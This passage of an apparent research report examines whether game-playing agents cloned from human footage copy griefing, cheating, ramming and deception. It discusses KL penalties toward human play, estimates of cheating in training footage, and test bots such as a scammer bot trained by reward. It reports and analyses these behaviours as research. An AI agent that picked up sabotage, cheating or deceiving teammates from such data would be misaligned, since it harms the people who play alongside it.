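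Phan and colleagues present this cheating as a problem of reinforcement learning. But they compared finished agents without varying the training, and all of these agents had first learned from human text, which contains plenty of cheating. Their experiments show that cheating is common after training for results, but not how much of it that training added.

### How human play can restrain an optimiser

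If optimisation leads agents to strategies that no person would use, designers can make the agent pay for departing from what people do. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, write the agent's objective as

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

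Here τ(a) is the probability that a clone of human players gives to action a, and π(a) is the agent's own probability. u(π) is the expected reward, and λ sets how heavily the agent is penalised for departing from the clone. At λ = 0 the agent maximises only reward, and at a very large λ it plays like the clone. If the clone gives an action a probability of zero, the agent can never take it, because the penalty would be infinite.

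When each action has a fixed value u(a), the best compromise is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a) / λ)

The agent starts from the human frequency of each action and multiplies it by a factor that depends on how well the action pays. Take a driver who can either pass cleanly or ram, with ramming worth one point more. Without a penalty, the agent always rams. With one, how often it rams depends on λ and on the players:

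| Share of players who ram | Agent rams, λ = 1 | Agent rams, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |

The penalty is heaviest for long schemes that hardly anyone uses. Always taking an action that people take 1% of the time incurs a penalty of λ log 100, or about 4.6λ. An exploit that needs 100 such actions in a row incurs about 460λ, so it has to bring in 100 times as much reward as a one-action exploit to be worthwhile. This should rule out many of the strange strategies that unrestrained optimisers find.

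Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in board games by applying the penalty while the agent searched for a move. In chess they started from Maia, a set of clones trained on players of particular ratings. The clone of players rated about 1900 correctly predicted 53.2% of those players' moves on its own and 54.3% with the penalized search. In chess and Go, with some settings, the agent won more than 90% of games against the clone without search and still predicted human moves better than the clone did.

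Diplomacy is closer to the problem of misconduct, because its seven players have to cooperate as well as compete. Jacob and colleagues report that when an earlier team started reinforcement learning from a clone of human players, cooperation broke down, so starting from human play was evidently not enough to preserve it. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 for departing from human-like play, Jacob and colleagues' own agent predicted human moves about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and predicted human moves better than that search did.

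None of these experiments counted misconduct. Attacking an ally in Diplomacy is aggressive but within the rules, and chess moves offer little opportunity for griefing. Baker and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in Minecraft but did not test how it affected the agent's treatment of other players.

### Restraint that depends on the players

But this restraint depends on how well the imitated players behave, as the table of ramming rates shows. Ramming earns the same point in every row. When one player in 100,000 rams, the penalty almost eliminates ramming, but when one in ten does, the agent rams more often than the players do, even at λ = 1. An agent held close to web footage would avoid bizarre exploits that no person has found but still use the ones common among players. Restricting the footage to winners may not help, because some winners cheat.

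If GT Sophy were anchored to human driving, its conduct would depend largely on whose driving was used. Champions racing in front of stewards also received penalties, and anonymous drivers in unsupervised online races are probably rougher.

Whether an act helps the agent win matters as much as how common it is among players. If 1% of players commit an act of vandalism that would set the agent back one point in lost time, an agent trained to win at λ = 0.2 would commit it only about 0.007% of the time. The same agent would ram 60% of the time if 1% of players did. Training for results should therefore suppress most griefing done for its own sake and multiply the fouls that help an agent win. A base agent would do both at about the same rate as players.

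## The case that humanlike agents should keep human faults

An agent that griefs exactly as often as human players do is a complete success by the standard of behavioural cloning. Some designers want something close to this, arguing that people make mistakes, lose their tempers and mislead each other, and that an agent that does none of this isn't much like a person. Critics reply that nobody wants to play with an agent that faithfully copies a vandal. The two sides disagree partly because "humanlike" has two meanings.

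### Doing what people do, and doing what people approve of

An agent can be humanlike in a statistical sense, meaning it does what people do about as often as they do it, or in an approving sense, meaning it behaves as people think a decent player should.

If players burn down a stranger's house in 1% of sessions on a Minecraft server, an agent that does the same in 1% of its sessions is humanlike in the first sense but not the second. The racing agent GT Sophy is closer to the reverse. It drove fairly cleanly after its makers corrected its ramming, but it beat champions, so hardly anyone drives like it.

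An agent can also have faults that people rarely show. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) describes a match in *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a game in which each side commands up to four soldiers. The computer player had two soldiers left and its opponent had one. One of the computer's soldiers was blocking the other's line of fire, so the computer shot through it, killing both that soldier and the opponent's last one, and won. The move was legal, but people rarely do this because they tend to avoid harming their own side.

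Most tests of humanlike play measure whether an observer takes the agent for a person. *Learning to Play* (2026) makes this point about Alan Turing's original test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The test rewards a machine for seeming human, so a machine may do better by hiding how good it is at arithmetic.

### What judges took for human

The best-known test of this kind in games is BotPrize, a competition in the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Bots (computer-controlled players) fought a roughly equal number of people, and every player carried a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot. UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012) reports that the two winning bots each received a humanness rating of 52%, while the human players averaged 40%.

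One winner was UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin. Jacob Schrum, one of its makers, said that when people have a grudge "they'll chase after an enemy even when it's not in their interests", and that the team could mimic this. The team also made the bot less accurate with distance and rapid movement, because a bot evolved only to eliminate enemies would end up with perfect aim. They then evolved the best fighter they could within those limits, using neuroevolution, which keeps and varies the neural networks that perform best.

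UT^2 is the best evidence for the view that faults make an opponent believable. But its 52% score is a rating of the whole bot, so it doesn't show how much the grudges contributed. Mihai Polceanu's *MirrorBot* describes the other winner, which took a different approach and scored 52.2% partly by imitating the people it met. Polceanu, Mora and colleagues explain in *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots* that it copied a nearby player's movements, jumps and choice of weapon after a delay about as long as human reaction time, but only if that player had not fired a dangerous weapon at it. A bot could therefore pass for human by responding to peaceful players as well as by pursuing enemies.

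The scores also depended heavily on how the organisers collected them. MirrorBot entered the 2014 contest unchanged, under a harder scoring system that combined first-person and third-person judgements. No person or bot reached 50%. The most humanlike person scored 49.7% and MirrorBot 46.7%, while the four people averaged about 42% and the six bots about 38%. On a low-gravity map, even the people looked like bots because they spent most of their time gliding through the air.

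Mistakes make an agent seem human only if they are the kind that people make. Świechowski and Ślęzak reviewed 54 papers and identified thirteen challenges in building humanlike agents, one of which is making believable mistakes. In the *Unreal Tournament* contests, judges quickly spotted bots that kept making the same error, since people usually learn from theirs. Getting stuck on the scenery also gave bots away. The review also discusses "tilt", the frustration that follows a run of losses and leads players to make worse decisions and sometimes to play more aggressively. An agent that copies tilt faithfully will therefore copy some of the aggression.

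Programs can detect differences between human and bot play without relying on anyone's impression. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to tell people from bots using logs of 93,195 *Tactical Troops* matches. All but about 3,500 of the matches were between two bots. The network received up to 250 recent states of each game, including maps of the soldiers' positions and running totals such as damage done and grenades used. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. When it labelled a player human, it was right 87% of the time, and it identified 81% of the human players.

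Those bots chose moves using hand-written scoring and search rather than by cloning human play, so the result isn't evidence of how easily a program could spot a clone. It does show why statistical similarity to humans is a poor guide to good conduct. One of the network's inputs was damage to a player's own side. If the people in the data sometimes shoot their own soldiers, a detector like this could rate an agent as less human for never doing so.

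A believable opponent is not necessarily an enjoyable one. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a chess study that measures the two separately, with one five-point scale for whether the opponent played like a human and another for whether the participant enjoyed the game. BotPrize's judging gun recorded only opinions about whether an opponent was humanlike.

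### Copies of particular players

Some games offer agents that imitate one particular player rather than people in general. In the fighting game *Killer Instinct*, a player can save a "shadow", a computer-controlled copy that others can fight at any hour. Xbox Wire's *Fear Your Shadow in Killer Instinct* advertised that shadows use their owners' combinations and "even make all of the same mistakes". The mistakes are useful because players can spar with their own shadow to find the weaknesses in their game. In GamesRadar+'s *Thought Shao Kahn was tough?*, Iron Galaxy engineer Bruce Hayles said that everything a shadow does in a fight is something its owner has done before.

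The human faults an agent keeps can include bad manners. Kotaku's *Killer Instinct’s Shadows AI Even Learns Your Dick Moves* describes a video of a shadow that copied its owner by celebrating a win with "teabagging", which means crouching repeatedly over a beaten opponent as an insult.

*Tekken 8* offers a similar feature called Super Ghost Battles. Bandai Namco's *TEKKEN 8* advertises ghosts that mimic a player's "behavior and quirks" as well as fighting style, and that become more accurate the more the player fights. GamesRadar+'s *After preserving the AI ghost of a fan's late brother* (2025) describes a player who asked the series producer, Katsuhiro Harada, for a copy of their dead brother's ghost, because fighting it felt like playing against him. A ghost with better habits would have been useless for that purpose.

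Fighting games are a favourable setting for such copies. Gamer Matters' *Killer Instinct’s Coolest Feature Lives On In Tekken 8* argues that copying should cause fewer problems there than in racing, since punching and kicking the opponent is all a player is supposed to do. In this report's terms, nearly all the violence a ghost could learn is in-rules aggression. The teabagging shadow is a mild exception that did its opponent no harm in the match. A copy of a Minecraft player who wrecks other people's buildings would do more harm.

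### Bad actors built for testing

For testing, developers may want an agent with serious faults. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a simulation that Facebook ran on its platform's real code but kept isolated from real users. Some of its bots learned to break the site's rules through reinforcement learning. For example, a bot playing a scammer earned reward for finding suitable victims, played by simpler bots that followed fixed rules. The system meanwhile searched for changes to the platform that would hinder the scammer without inconveniencing ordinary users. If a bot found a new way around the rules, engineers could block it before a real scammer used it.

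A scammer bot can be useful for this even if no human scammer behaves like it, and Facebook trained its bots using rewards. But Ahlgren and colleagues thought that protecting ordinary users would also require bots that imitate real bad actors reasonably closely, and simulated victims who respond as real people do.

Faithfulness to human behaviour matters most when the aim is to predict how well a measure will work. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) had a language model play the users of a social network. Their program ran each conversation with and without moderation and kept everything else the same. They tried three sets of instructions and used the KL divergence to measure how far the toxicity of the simulated posts was from that of real Reddit comments. Instructions that didn't mention toxic language gave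 a divergence of 1.37, and instructions that permitted it gave 0.57. Telling the model to fit its toxicity to the user and the situation lowered the divergence to 0.07, so they used that version. In the simulation, warnings tailored to each user worked better than a standard warning. The simulation could compare the two kinds of warning only because some of its users behaved badly enough to be warned.

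Models trained to behave well can be poor at simulating people who misbehave. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) used simulated trolls to test AI programs that steer online discussions. The trolls were toxic, but sometimes stereotyped and unsubtle. The other simulated users tended to ignore them unless told to react to provocation. The researchers attributed this to training that discourages models from engaging with toxic content. Removing every fault from an agent could therefore deprive developers of a realistic test subject, and perhaps make the agent worse at recognising misconduct (see the section on filtering).

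Bad actors might also be useful practice partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense. Agents that practised with a mixed pool of opponents learned to cooperate, while those that met only another learning agent ended up betraying each other. The pool included randomly generated strategies, not copies of people, so the experiment supports varied practice partners more than humanlike ones. Practice against aggressive opponents can also make an agent too timid, as GT Sophy's makers found.

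No one in these studies trained an agent to imitate griefers from game footage. A studio could plausibly train one to test its reporting tools on a private server. This seems the best argument for building an agent with the worst human faults, but it applies only if the agent is kept away from the public.

### Who puts up with the faults

Outside a test, an agent's faults affect the people who play with it. In *Tekken 8*, players choose a ghost from the profile of someone in the same lobby, so they have a fair idea of how it will play. But a person who joins a building server hasn't agreed to let an agent destroy their house so that it seems more human.

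The racing series *Forza* filled races with "Drivatars", opponents that imitate real players' driving. Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive Like* (2023) notes that the games eventually needed a "Limit Aggression" switch. Such a switch is a simple way to ask for consent, but it works only for players who know it exists, and in a shared world one player's choice may affect the others.

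Copying also lets one person's conduct reach many more matches. A human griefer plays one match at a time and a moderator can ban them, but a copy of that player can be in thousands of matches at once and stays after the ban unless someone removes it. The share of matches with a griefer might not rise if a game picked its copies evenly from all its players, but if it kept reusing a few copies, everyone could regularly meet the same bad driver. Something like this happened with bowie knife99, an aggressive Drivatar in *Forza Horizon 6* that many players met and some enjoyed fighting back against. 80 Level's *Aggressive NPC Driver Terrorizes Forza Horizon 6 Players* adds that nobody has identified the person behind it or knows whether they drive that way.

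It is also unclear which humans an agent should copy. Human diversity is the first of the thirteen challenges Świechowski and Ślęzak discuss, and they cite a scheme that divides players into killers, socialisers, achievers and explorers. An agent can't resemble all four at once. They expect training on the general population to produce something like an average player. Andreas's experiment with text suggests that a model might instead imitate one type of person at a time, so a user might get an explorer in one session and a killer in the next.

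Anyone who trains a humanlike agent chooses which people it copies. Fidone and colleagues had to make this choice openly. They took 25 personality profiles spread across the range found among Reddit users and deliberately added five unusual ones. A company that trains on whatever footage it can find makes the same choice without examining it, and people who upload gameplay videos aren't a random sample of players. "It's only human" is a weak defence of the agent's conduct, because the company could have copied other humans.

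### Choosing faults one by one

A designer can accept much of both arguments by keeping faults such as hesitation, forgetfulness and imperfect aim while excluding sabotage and vandalism.

Turn 10, the studio behind *Forza Motorsport*, has tried two ways of giving computer opponents human faults. Before *Forza Motorsport 5* came out in 2013, the studio's Dan Greenawalt said that Drivatars would learn from real players to cut corners, but that the game would not record anyone driving backwards or spinning in circles. ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI* quotes him as saying that "there are certain things it's simply not allowed to even learn". Ten years later the studio stopped copying players' driving. Esaki (2023), in *Forza Motorsport’s New AI and Physics Make Every Race Competitive*, wrote that the new opponents would drive less aggressively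 but still make natural mistakes, such as braking too late and running wide.

If griefing is rare, leaving it out makes an agent only slightly less believable. Suppose players grief in 1% of sessions, and an agent matches them in every respect except that it never griefs. An observer watches one session, which is equally likely to come from a player or the agent, and has to say which it was. The best strategy is to answer "player" after any griefing and "agent" otherwise. This strategy is right for all of the agent's sessions and 1% of the players', or 50.5% overall, barely better than guessing at random. Even 300 sessions without griefing wouldn't be conclusive, since 300 randomly chosen player sessions would include no griefing about 5% of the time.

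Believability is a reasonable argument for keeping common faults but a poor one for keeping rare misconduct. Where misconduct is common, as reckless driving may be in online races, players would more easily notice its removal, but few would complain that their opponents behaved too well.

Sorting faults by name isn't enough, however, because the same mistake can be harmless or harmful depending on who is nearby. A driver who brakes too late on an empty track runs wide and loses a second, but in traffic the same driver hits the car in front. It is more useful to ask whom the fault harms and whether they accepted the risk. Racing drivers accept some accidental contact, but the owner of a house on an ordinary building server hasn't accepted accidental damage to it.

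### Whether a bluff can be kept without the betrayal

Deception is a harder case than late braking. A poker player bluffs by betting heavily on a weak hand so that the others fold. In a team shooter, a saboteur might lead teammates into an ambush by signalling that a corridor is clear. Both players have to work out what others believe and then act to make them believe something false. If this is a single skill, a designer can't remove an agent's ability to betray teammates without also removing its ability to bluff.

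The middle position is still coherent, because it is a rule about conduct, not skill. Many people bluff at cards and are honest with their friends. Players of poker and Diplomacy have agreed to deceive each other, but the teammates in the corridor have not. Whether training can teach an agent this distinction is an empirical question.

Language models give some reason for doubt. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how faithfully models play fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains, and found that they did worse as the characters became less moral. Deceitful and manipulative characters were among the hardest, and the models often played them as crudely aggressive instead. A villain in a story deceives no real person, so a model that had properly learned to tell real deception from fictional deception should have no trouble playing one. Safety training may be responsible, according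 to the paper. If so, training models not to deceive people has also made them worse at portraying deception in fiction, although they could still do it clumsily.

Researchers who train cooperative agents face a related problem. To make an agent robust, they pair it with partners trained to expose its weaknesses, but those partners tend to learn sabotage, which spoils the task without teaching the agent anything useful. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that an earlier remedy failed in its environments and proposes a new method that keeps this kind of training while preventing the sabotage.

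In many team games, the screen marks teammates with a colour or a name, so the agent has the information it needs to tell a bluff from a betrayal. It usually has less information about who owns a house. Sabotage that looks like incompetence is harder to identify. Some players lose on purpose by repeatedly walking into enemy fire, and beginners do the same by accident. One short clip may not show which is which. Over several matches the beginner will probably improve, but a clone with only a few seconds of memory can't use that evidence. It would learn one habit of walking into fire, at the combined rate of both groups.

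A designer who clones players and wants to keep only their clumsiness would have to follow each player across many recordings. Adding the faults by hand avoids this. UT^2 missed distant targets because its makers limited its aim, so none of its misses could have been copied from a player trying to lose. But an agent built this way has only the faults its designers thought of, and Świechowski and Ślęzak still consider choosing believable mistakes a significant challenge.

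## How much misconduct the footage contains

An ideal clone misbehaves about as often as the players it copies, so the size of the problem depends largely on the share of play in which the person recording is griefing or cheating. If a stranger blows up a Minecraft player's house while that player is recording, the video shows griefing, but the key presses that go with it are the victim's, so an agent trained on it learns how people react to an explosion.

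Hardly any published figures directly measure the share of footage that contains misconduct. Surveys record what players say others have done to them, and moderation reports count punishments. Some game companies estimate how many matches included a cheater, which is more useful but still has to be converted into a share of footage.

### What players report

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other forms of hate, surveys people who play online every year. Its report *Hate is No Game* is based on a survey of 1,971 Americans aged 10 to 45 in August 2023. Of the adults, 76% had experienced harassment in online games in the previous six months. Harassment included name-calling and trolling as well as disrupted play.

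The 76% figure is a poor guide to how often harassment happens. If every match carries the same risk and a typical adult played 20 matches in those six months, a 7% risk per match would produce that figure. If they played 500, a 0.3% risk would be enough.

ADL also sponsored Schrier's study *Playing with Hate*. Students and other young adults played four popular shooters in one-hour sessions, using names such as "Proud2BJewish" and "Proud2BMexican", and recorded harassment in 49% of 249 sessions. An hour holds about three matches, so if harassment occurs independently in each match, about one match in five had some.

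That high rate combines slurs, trash talk and disrupted play, so it doesn't measure griefing alone. The names were also chosen to test whether they attracted hostility. Some incidents were clearly griefing, such as teammates deliberately shooting a participant, but Schrier gives no separate figure for these. ADL's research has found that most hate and harassment happens over voice chat, which an agent trained on screens and button presses can't learn to imitate. One player can also skew a small sample. In *Counter-Strike 2*, 80% of the sessions played under a neutral name had harassment or disruption, mainly because of a player who broadcast religious sermons.

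Victims' reports also make misconduct look more common than it is among players, since one griefer can spoil a match for everyone else. Simulation Daily reports an illustration by a designer at Riot Games, which makes *League of Legends*, a game between two teams of five. The designer said that if every player has a 5% chance of being disruptive, a player has a 50% chance of seeing disruption within four games. The exact figure is 56% counting only the player's four teammates, and 84% counting all nine other players. Most players could therefore encounter disruption in a single evening even though 95% of the play was fine. The 5% is hypothetical, but the gap between how many players are disruptive and how many encounter disruption is real.

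Asking players what they have done themselves would be better. Schrier cites a 2024 survey by Rachel Kowert and colleagues in which 31% of 432 players said they had taken part in harassing others. But this figure doesn't distinguish players who lost their temper once from those who harass others every night.

### What moderators count

Moderation figures depend heavily on what the moderators can detect. In 2025, Riot Games announced better detection of griefing in *League of Legends* in its */dev* series. It estimated that the new system would ban about ten times as many players a day for ruining games as its existing gameplay detection did. By that estimate, the existing system was missing at least nine in ten of the players the new one would ban, so its ban counts would have greatly understated how common griefing was.

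Some of the misconduct that moderators count never reaches the footage. Inven Global's *'LoL' Autofill Matchmaking Hits 91%, Dodge Rate Drops to 3%* (2026) reports that Riot now closes 2,000 pre-game lobbies a day because a player has, for example, picked an obviously unsuitable character to sabotage the team or refused to play their assigned position. These matches don't take place, so nobody can record them. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of lobbies.

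Players' complaints are even less reliable. In 2020, mirageofpenguins wrote in */dev* that 4.5% of ranked *League of Legends* games drew at least one report of forbidden software. Yet an average player in the middle ranks met someone using a script (a program that plays part of the game for its user) only once in about 500 ranked games. One complaint was that the accused "didn't ban Maokai", a character players can exclude before the match.

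### How many matches have a cheater

Riot and the publisher EA have both released the share of matches that contain a cheater. The *Valorant* figures in the table come from *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, by Phillip Koskinas, who works on Riot's anti-cheat software, Vanguard, and wrote the 2020 post as mirageofpenguins. The *League of Legends* figures come from his 2024 post under the same name, in */dev*, and from Dot Esports' *Riot data suggests 10 percent of LoL’s high Elo games have had*. The figures for the shooter *Battlefield 6* come from EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) reports for January and June, and from Kicevski (2026), in *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*.

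| Game and period | Matches with a cheater |
|---|---|
| *Valorant*, ranked, January 2025, worldwide | under 1% |
| *Valorant*, ranked, Brazil, brief peak | 10% |
| *League of Legends*, ranked, mid-2024 | 0.5% |
| *League of Legends*, Master rank, first half of 2023 | over 10% |
| *Battlefield 6*, January 2026 | 2.4% to 3.6% |
| *Battlefield 6*, June 2026 | 5.5% to 6.6% |
| *Battlefield 6*, September 2026 | 3.3% to 3.6% |

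The companies don't count in quite the same way. EA includes any match with a confirmed or suspected cheater, and it bases suspicion partly on player reports and gameplay footage on social media. It also revises its figures as evidence comes in. EA first put the rate for 31 December 2025 at 3.09% and lowered it to 2.28% a month later. Part of the rise in January came from better detection of six "stealth" cheats, whose users avoid doing anything conspicuous. The rate can therefore rise without any increase in cheating.

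PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* reports that players questioned how EA can count cheaters it never catches. Including suspects helps, but the total still omits cheaters nobody suspects.

These rates are still far more informative than totals of blocked attempts. A blocked attempt never affected a match, so it leaves no misconduct for an agent to copy. EA blocked 226,592 attempts to cheat or tamper with the game in June and 439,945 in September, yet a smaller share of September's matches had a cheater.

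In early 2023, cheats were common in *League of Legends* games at Master, one of the highest ranks, so anyone selecting footage of strong players to train a strong agent would have drawn on those games. The overall cheating rate fell after Riot brought Vanguard to the game in 2024, but videos recorded before then are still available to train on.

### From matches to hours

EA_Leeuw, a community manager at EA, suggests reading the match rate in *Battlefield 6* as a player's chance of meeting a cheater. A clone imitates the player who made the recording, and the chance that this player is the cheater is much lower.

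*NitroGen* trained an agent on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. If a dataset of that size contained only ranked *Valorant*, and 1% of matches had a cheater, the top of Koskinas's worldwide range, then 400 hours would come from matches with a cheater, assuming those matches last as long as others.

*Valorant* has two teams of five, so each match could be recorded from ten points of view. Assume that each affected match has exactly one cheater, that the collection draws equally on all ten players, that the cheater uses the software throughout, and that Riot's count misses nobody. A tenth of the 400 hours then shows the cheater's own play:

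40,000 × 0.01 × 1/10 = 40 hours

The other 360 hours show honest players who happened to share a match with a cheater.

Several of these assumptions are certainly wrong. Undetected cheaters would raise the figure, and cheaters who use the software only when losing would lower it. The real *NitroGen* collection also covers many kinds of game, and cheating in a single-player game harms no opponent. Still, 40 hours is a reasonable first estimate. It is only 0.1% of the collection, but at 20 actions a second it contains nearly 2.9 million actions.

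One cheater makes up a smaller share of the players in a larger match. *Battlefield 6* had a match rate of 3.41% at the end of September, over three times the rate assumed for *Valorant*. But if every match had 64 players and each affected match had one cheater, cheaters would supply about 0.05% of the points of view, half the *Valorant* share.

Griefing could easily be a bigger problem than cheating. If the Riot designer's illustrative 5% were the true share of disruptive players, those players would have recorded 2,000 of the 40,000 hours, 50 times as much as the cheaters. Much of that might be rude chat or a few bad minutes in an otherwise normal match. But Riot's ban figures are also consistent with a griefing rate ten times higher or lower, so the total amount of misconduct in such a collection is very uncertain.

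### How selection changes the mix

The estimate of 40 hours assumed that cheaters' recordings are as likely as anyone else's to end up in the collection. Write q for the share of all play in which the person at the controls is misbehaving, and suppose that such play enters the collection w times as often as other play. Its share of the collection is then

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With the same assumptions as before, the hours of cheating in a 40,000-hour collection are:

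| How often cheaters' play enters the collection | 1% of matches have a cheater | 10% of matches have a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as often as other play | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| Equally often | 40 hours | 400 hours |
| Ten times as often | 396 hours | 3,670 hours |

Selection can therefore matter as much as the difference between a normal month worldwide and the worst weeks in Brazil. No one has measured w for any of the usual sources of footage, but we can say something about its direction.

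A game company's full logs of every match should come closest to w = 1, because no player decides what to include. But full logs also contain play that no human produced. According to mirageofpenguins, bots spent more than a million hours a day in *League of Legends* before Vanguard, mostly to prepare accounts for sale, and Vanguard cut this to under 5,000. One day of the earlier bot play would fill the 40,000-hour collection 25 times. An agent cloned from those uncleaned logs would learn partly from bots that, according to the post, "die to towers", the game's fixed defences.

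How much misconduct appears in video from public servers depends on the servers. One Minecraft server may ban players for breaking a stranger's fence, while players on an anarchy server may spend most of their time destroying things. Footage scraped from both will reflect how much each community records, not how many people play there.

People who make tutorials have good reason to show ordinary play, so OpenAI's search for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" probably found less griefing than a random sample of Minecraft play would contain. People who stream their play live also take a risk if they cheat with their account name on the screen.

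That risk doesn't deter people who are advertising the cheat. Koskinas describes cheat developers who encourage customers to show off the software on TikTok in return for a vague promise of free subscriptions. These customers try to sell as many subscriptions as they can before they are banned. The median *Valorant* cheater in 2024 finished only six games before Riot banned the account, and some respond by cheating as blatantly as possible. A ban doesn't delete videos of the account's games, so footage of this extreme cheating can stay in a training set for years.

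Short clips are the most selective kind of footage because players mostly upload unusual moments, such as a remarkable shot, a ridiculous death or a prank on a friend. If one moment in 1,000 is a prank and players are 50 times as likely to upload a prank as any other moment, pranks make up almost 5% of the clips. Some of those clips will come from the victim, though, and the actions they record will be innocent. For example, a player might upload the moment a teammate shot them in the back to complain about griefing.

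### Medal's clips

The largest known collection of this kind belongs to Medal, the clip-sharing service that supplies General Intuition. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that Medal has more than 17 million monthly players and is on track for 3 billion uploads a year, or about 176 per monthly player. In June, Dina's *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (2026) had reported 2 billion uploads a year.

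General Intuition also hopes to use models trained on these clips in robots and self-driving cars. Medal has said that players can opt out of having their clips used this way. Dina reports that OpenAI once offered $500 million for the data.

According to Takahashi, chief executive Pim de Witte said that on any one day the company's data includes more accidents from simulated driving and flying than happen in the United States. He said this helps the company build agents and world models that can handle events that are hard to predict. A world model is a program that predicts what will happen next in an environment, given what the agent does.

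The argument is sensible for a world model. A model trained without any collisions will be bad at predicting them, and the cars crumple the same way whether the driver crashed by mistake or rammed someone for fun. But plain cloning trains an agent to copy whatever the driver did before the crash, so footage that improves a company's world model could make its agent worse if the company clones all of it.

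De Witte didn't say how many of the recorded crashes were deliberate, and accidental ones aren't misconduct. But the remark shows that a company can have a commercial reason to keep rare and violent moments. Even if the person recording misbehaved in only one clip in 1,000, Medal would receive 3 million such clips a year.

### What a viewer would miss

All the measured rates above are for games, not for collections of training footage. The OpenAI and *NitroGen* teams cleaned their data, but neither team's checks counted griefing or cheating.

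A team could estimate how much misconduct its footage contains by having people watch a random sample. If they watched 3,000 randomly chosen recordings and found no misconduct, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one recording in 1,000 contained any, provided they would have recognised it. Cheating can be hard to recognise. mirageofpenguins wrote in 2020 that people were finding it harder to tell a professional *League of Legends* player from a simple script that dodges attacks after a randomised delay.

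Software that shows opponents through walls can be even harder to spot. It may draw the hidden opponents in a layer that the recording program doesn't capture, or show them on a second screen, so that the only evidence in the video is how the player moves.

When an opponent is behind one of two doors at the end of a corridor, an honest player with no clue checks both, while a cheater aims at the correct door before anything is visible. In the recordings, the screen looks the same whichever door hides the opponent, so the model can't learn how the cheater chose. If cheaters make up 2% of the players who reach this spot, and the opponent is equally likely to be behind either door, the best clone will copy the cheater's confident aim 2% of the time, split evenly between the doors, and half of those guesses will be wrong.

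This is the same problem as in Ortega and colleagues' example of an expert who always opens the box with the prize. A clone with a memory could make it worse by treating its own aim as evidence of where an opponent is. In the cheaters' footage, an early turn to the left is always followed by an opponent on the left, so a clone that turns left may fire before it can tell whether anyone is there.

Honest players also act on information that a silent video leaves out, such as the sound of footsteps or a teammate telling them which door to watch. To a model trained only on images, a player who heard an opponent can look exactly like one who is cheating. Aiming with no visible reason is therefore poor evidence of cheating, and a reviewer would need at least the sound to judge it.

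Some cheats use only what is on the screen. Koskinas describes the "pixelbot", popular in Brazil, which searches each frame for an enemy's outline and moves the aim towards it. A clone trained on human footage has access to the same information, so it could learn the pixelbot's effect almost completely.

Whether an agent learns an aiming cheat from footage may depend on how the team labelled the video. An inverse dynamics model would record the cheat's sudden swing as the player's own mouse movement. An on-screen display of the player's controller, like those *NitroGen* relied on, might show the stick at rest while the view swings to the target, so the label would record no movement by the player.

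## Whether trained agents have been seen to copy misconduct

Researchers have trained agents to imitate human players in several games and compared the agents with the players. They measured where the agents went, how they aimed and how often they died, but did not count griefing or cheating. The longest record of agents copying players' bad conduct comes from the racing series *Forza*, and it consists mainly of what developers told journalists.

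### A Counter-Strike agent that fired at chickens

In the deathmatch mode of the team shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, two teams shoot at each other, and players who die return at a random place. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, by Pearce and Zhu, describes an agent that learned this mode largely from footage of strangers playing.

Pearce and Zhu joined matches on the official public servers as spectators and recorded 95 hours of play. A spectator can't see which keys a player presses, so they wrote rules to work this out from the game's data. For instance, if a player's ammunition dropped between two frames, the player must have fired. They trained the agent to imitate this footage, then trained it further on a little over three hours of play by one person in the top 10% of players.

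The finished agent killed 3.72 opponents a minute against the game's medium-difficulty bots. A casual player managed 3.51 and a strong one 7.80.

To compare styles, Pearce and Zhu divided the map into a grid and recorded how much time the agent spent in each square. They then calculated how far this pattern was from that of each group of players, where zero means identical. The agent cloned only from public play was 0.447 from the public players, while the game's own bots were 0.624 from them. After the extra training, the agent was 0.349 from the strong player and 0.941 from the public players. The strong player was 0.977 from the public players, so three hours of one person's play had largely replaced the routes the agent learned from 95 hours of everyone else's.

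Routes are common behaviour, however. The nearest thing to a rare bad habit in this study is that the agent, before the extra training, sometimes fired at the chickens that wander around the map. Pearce and Zhu list this among its playful, humanlike quirks. Shooting a chicken doesn't help a team win, so this looks like a habit copied from players, but the agent saw the game at only 280 by 150 pixels and may have mistaken the chickens for enemies. Pearce and Zhu don't report how often players or the agent shot at chickens, which would help to tell the two explanations apart.

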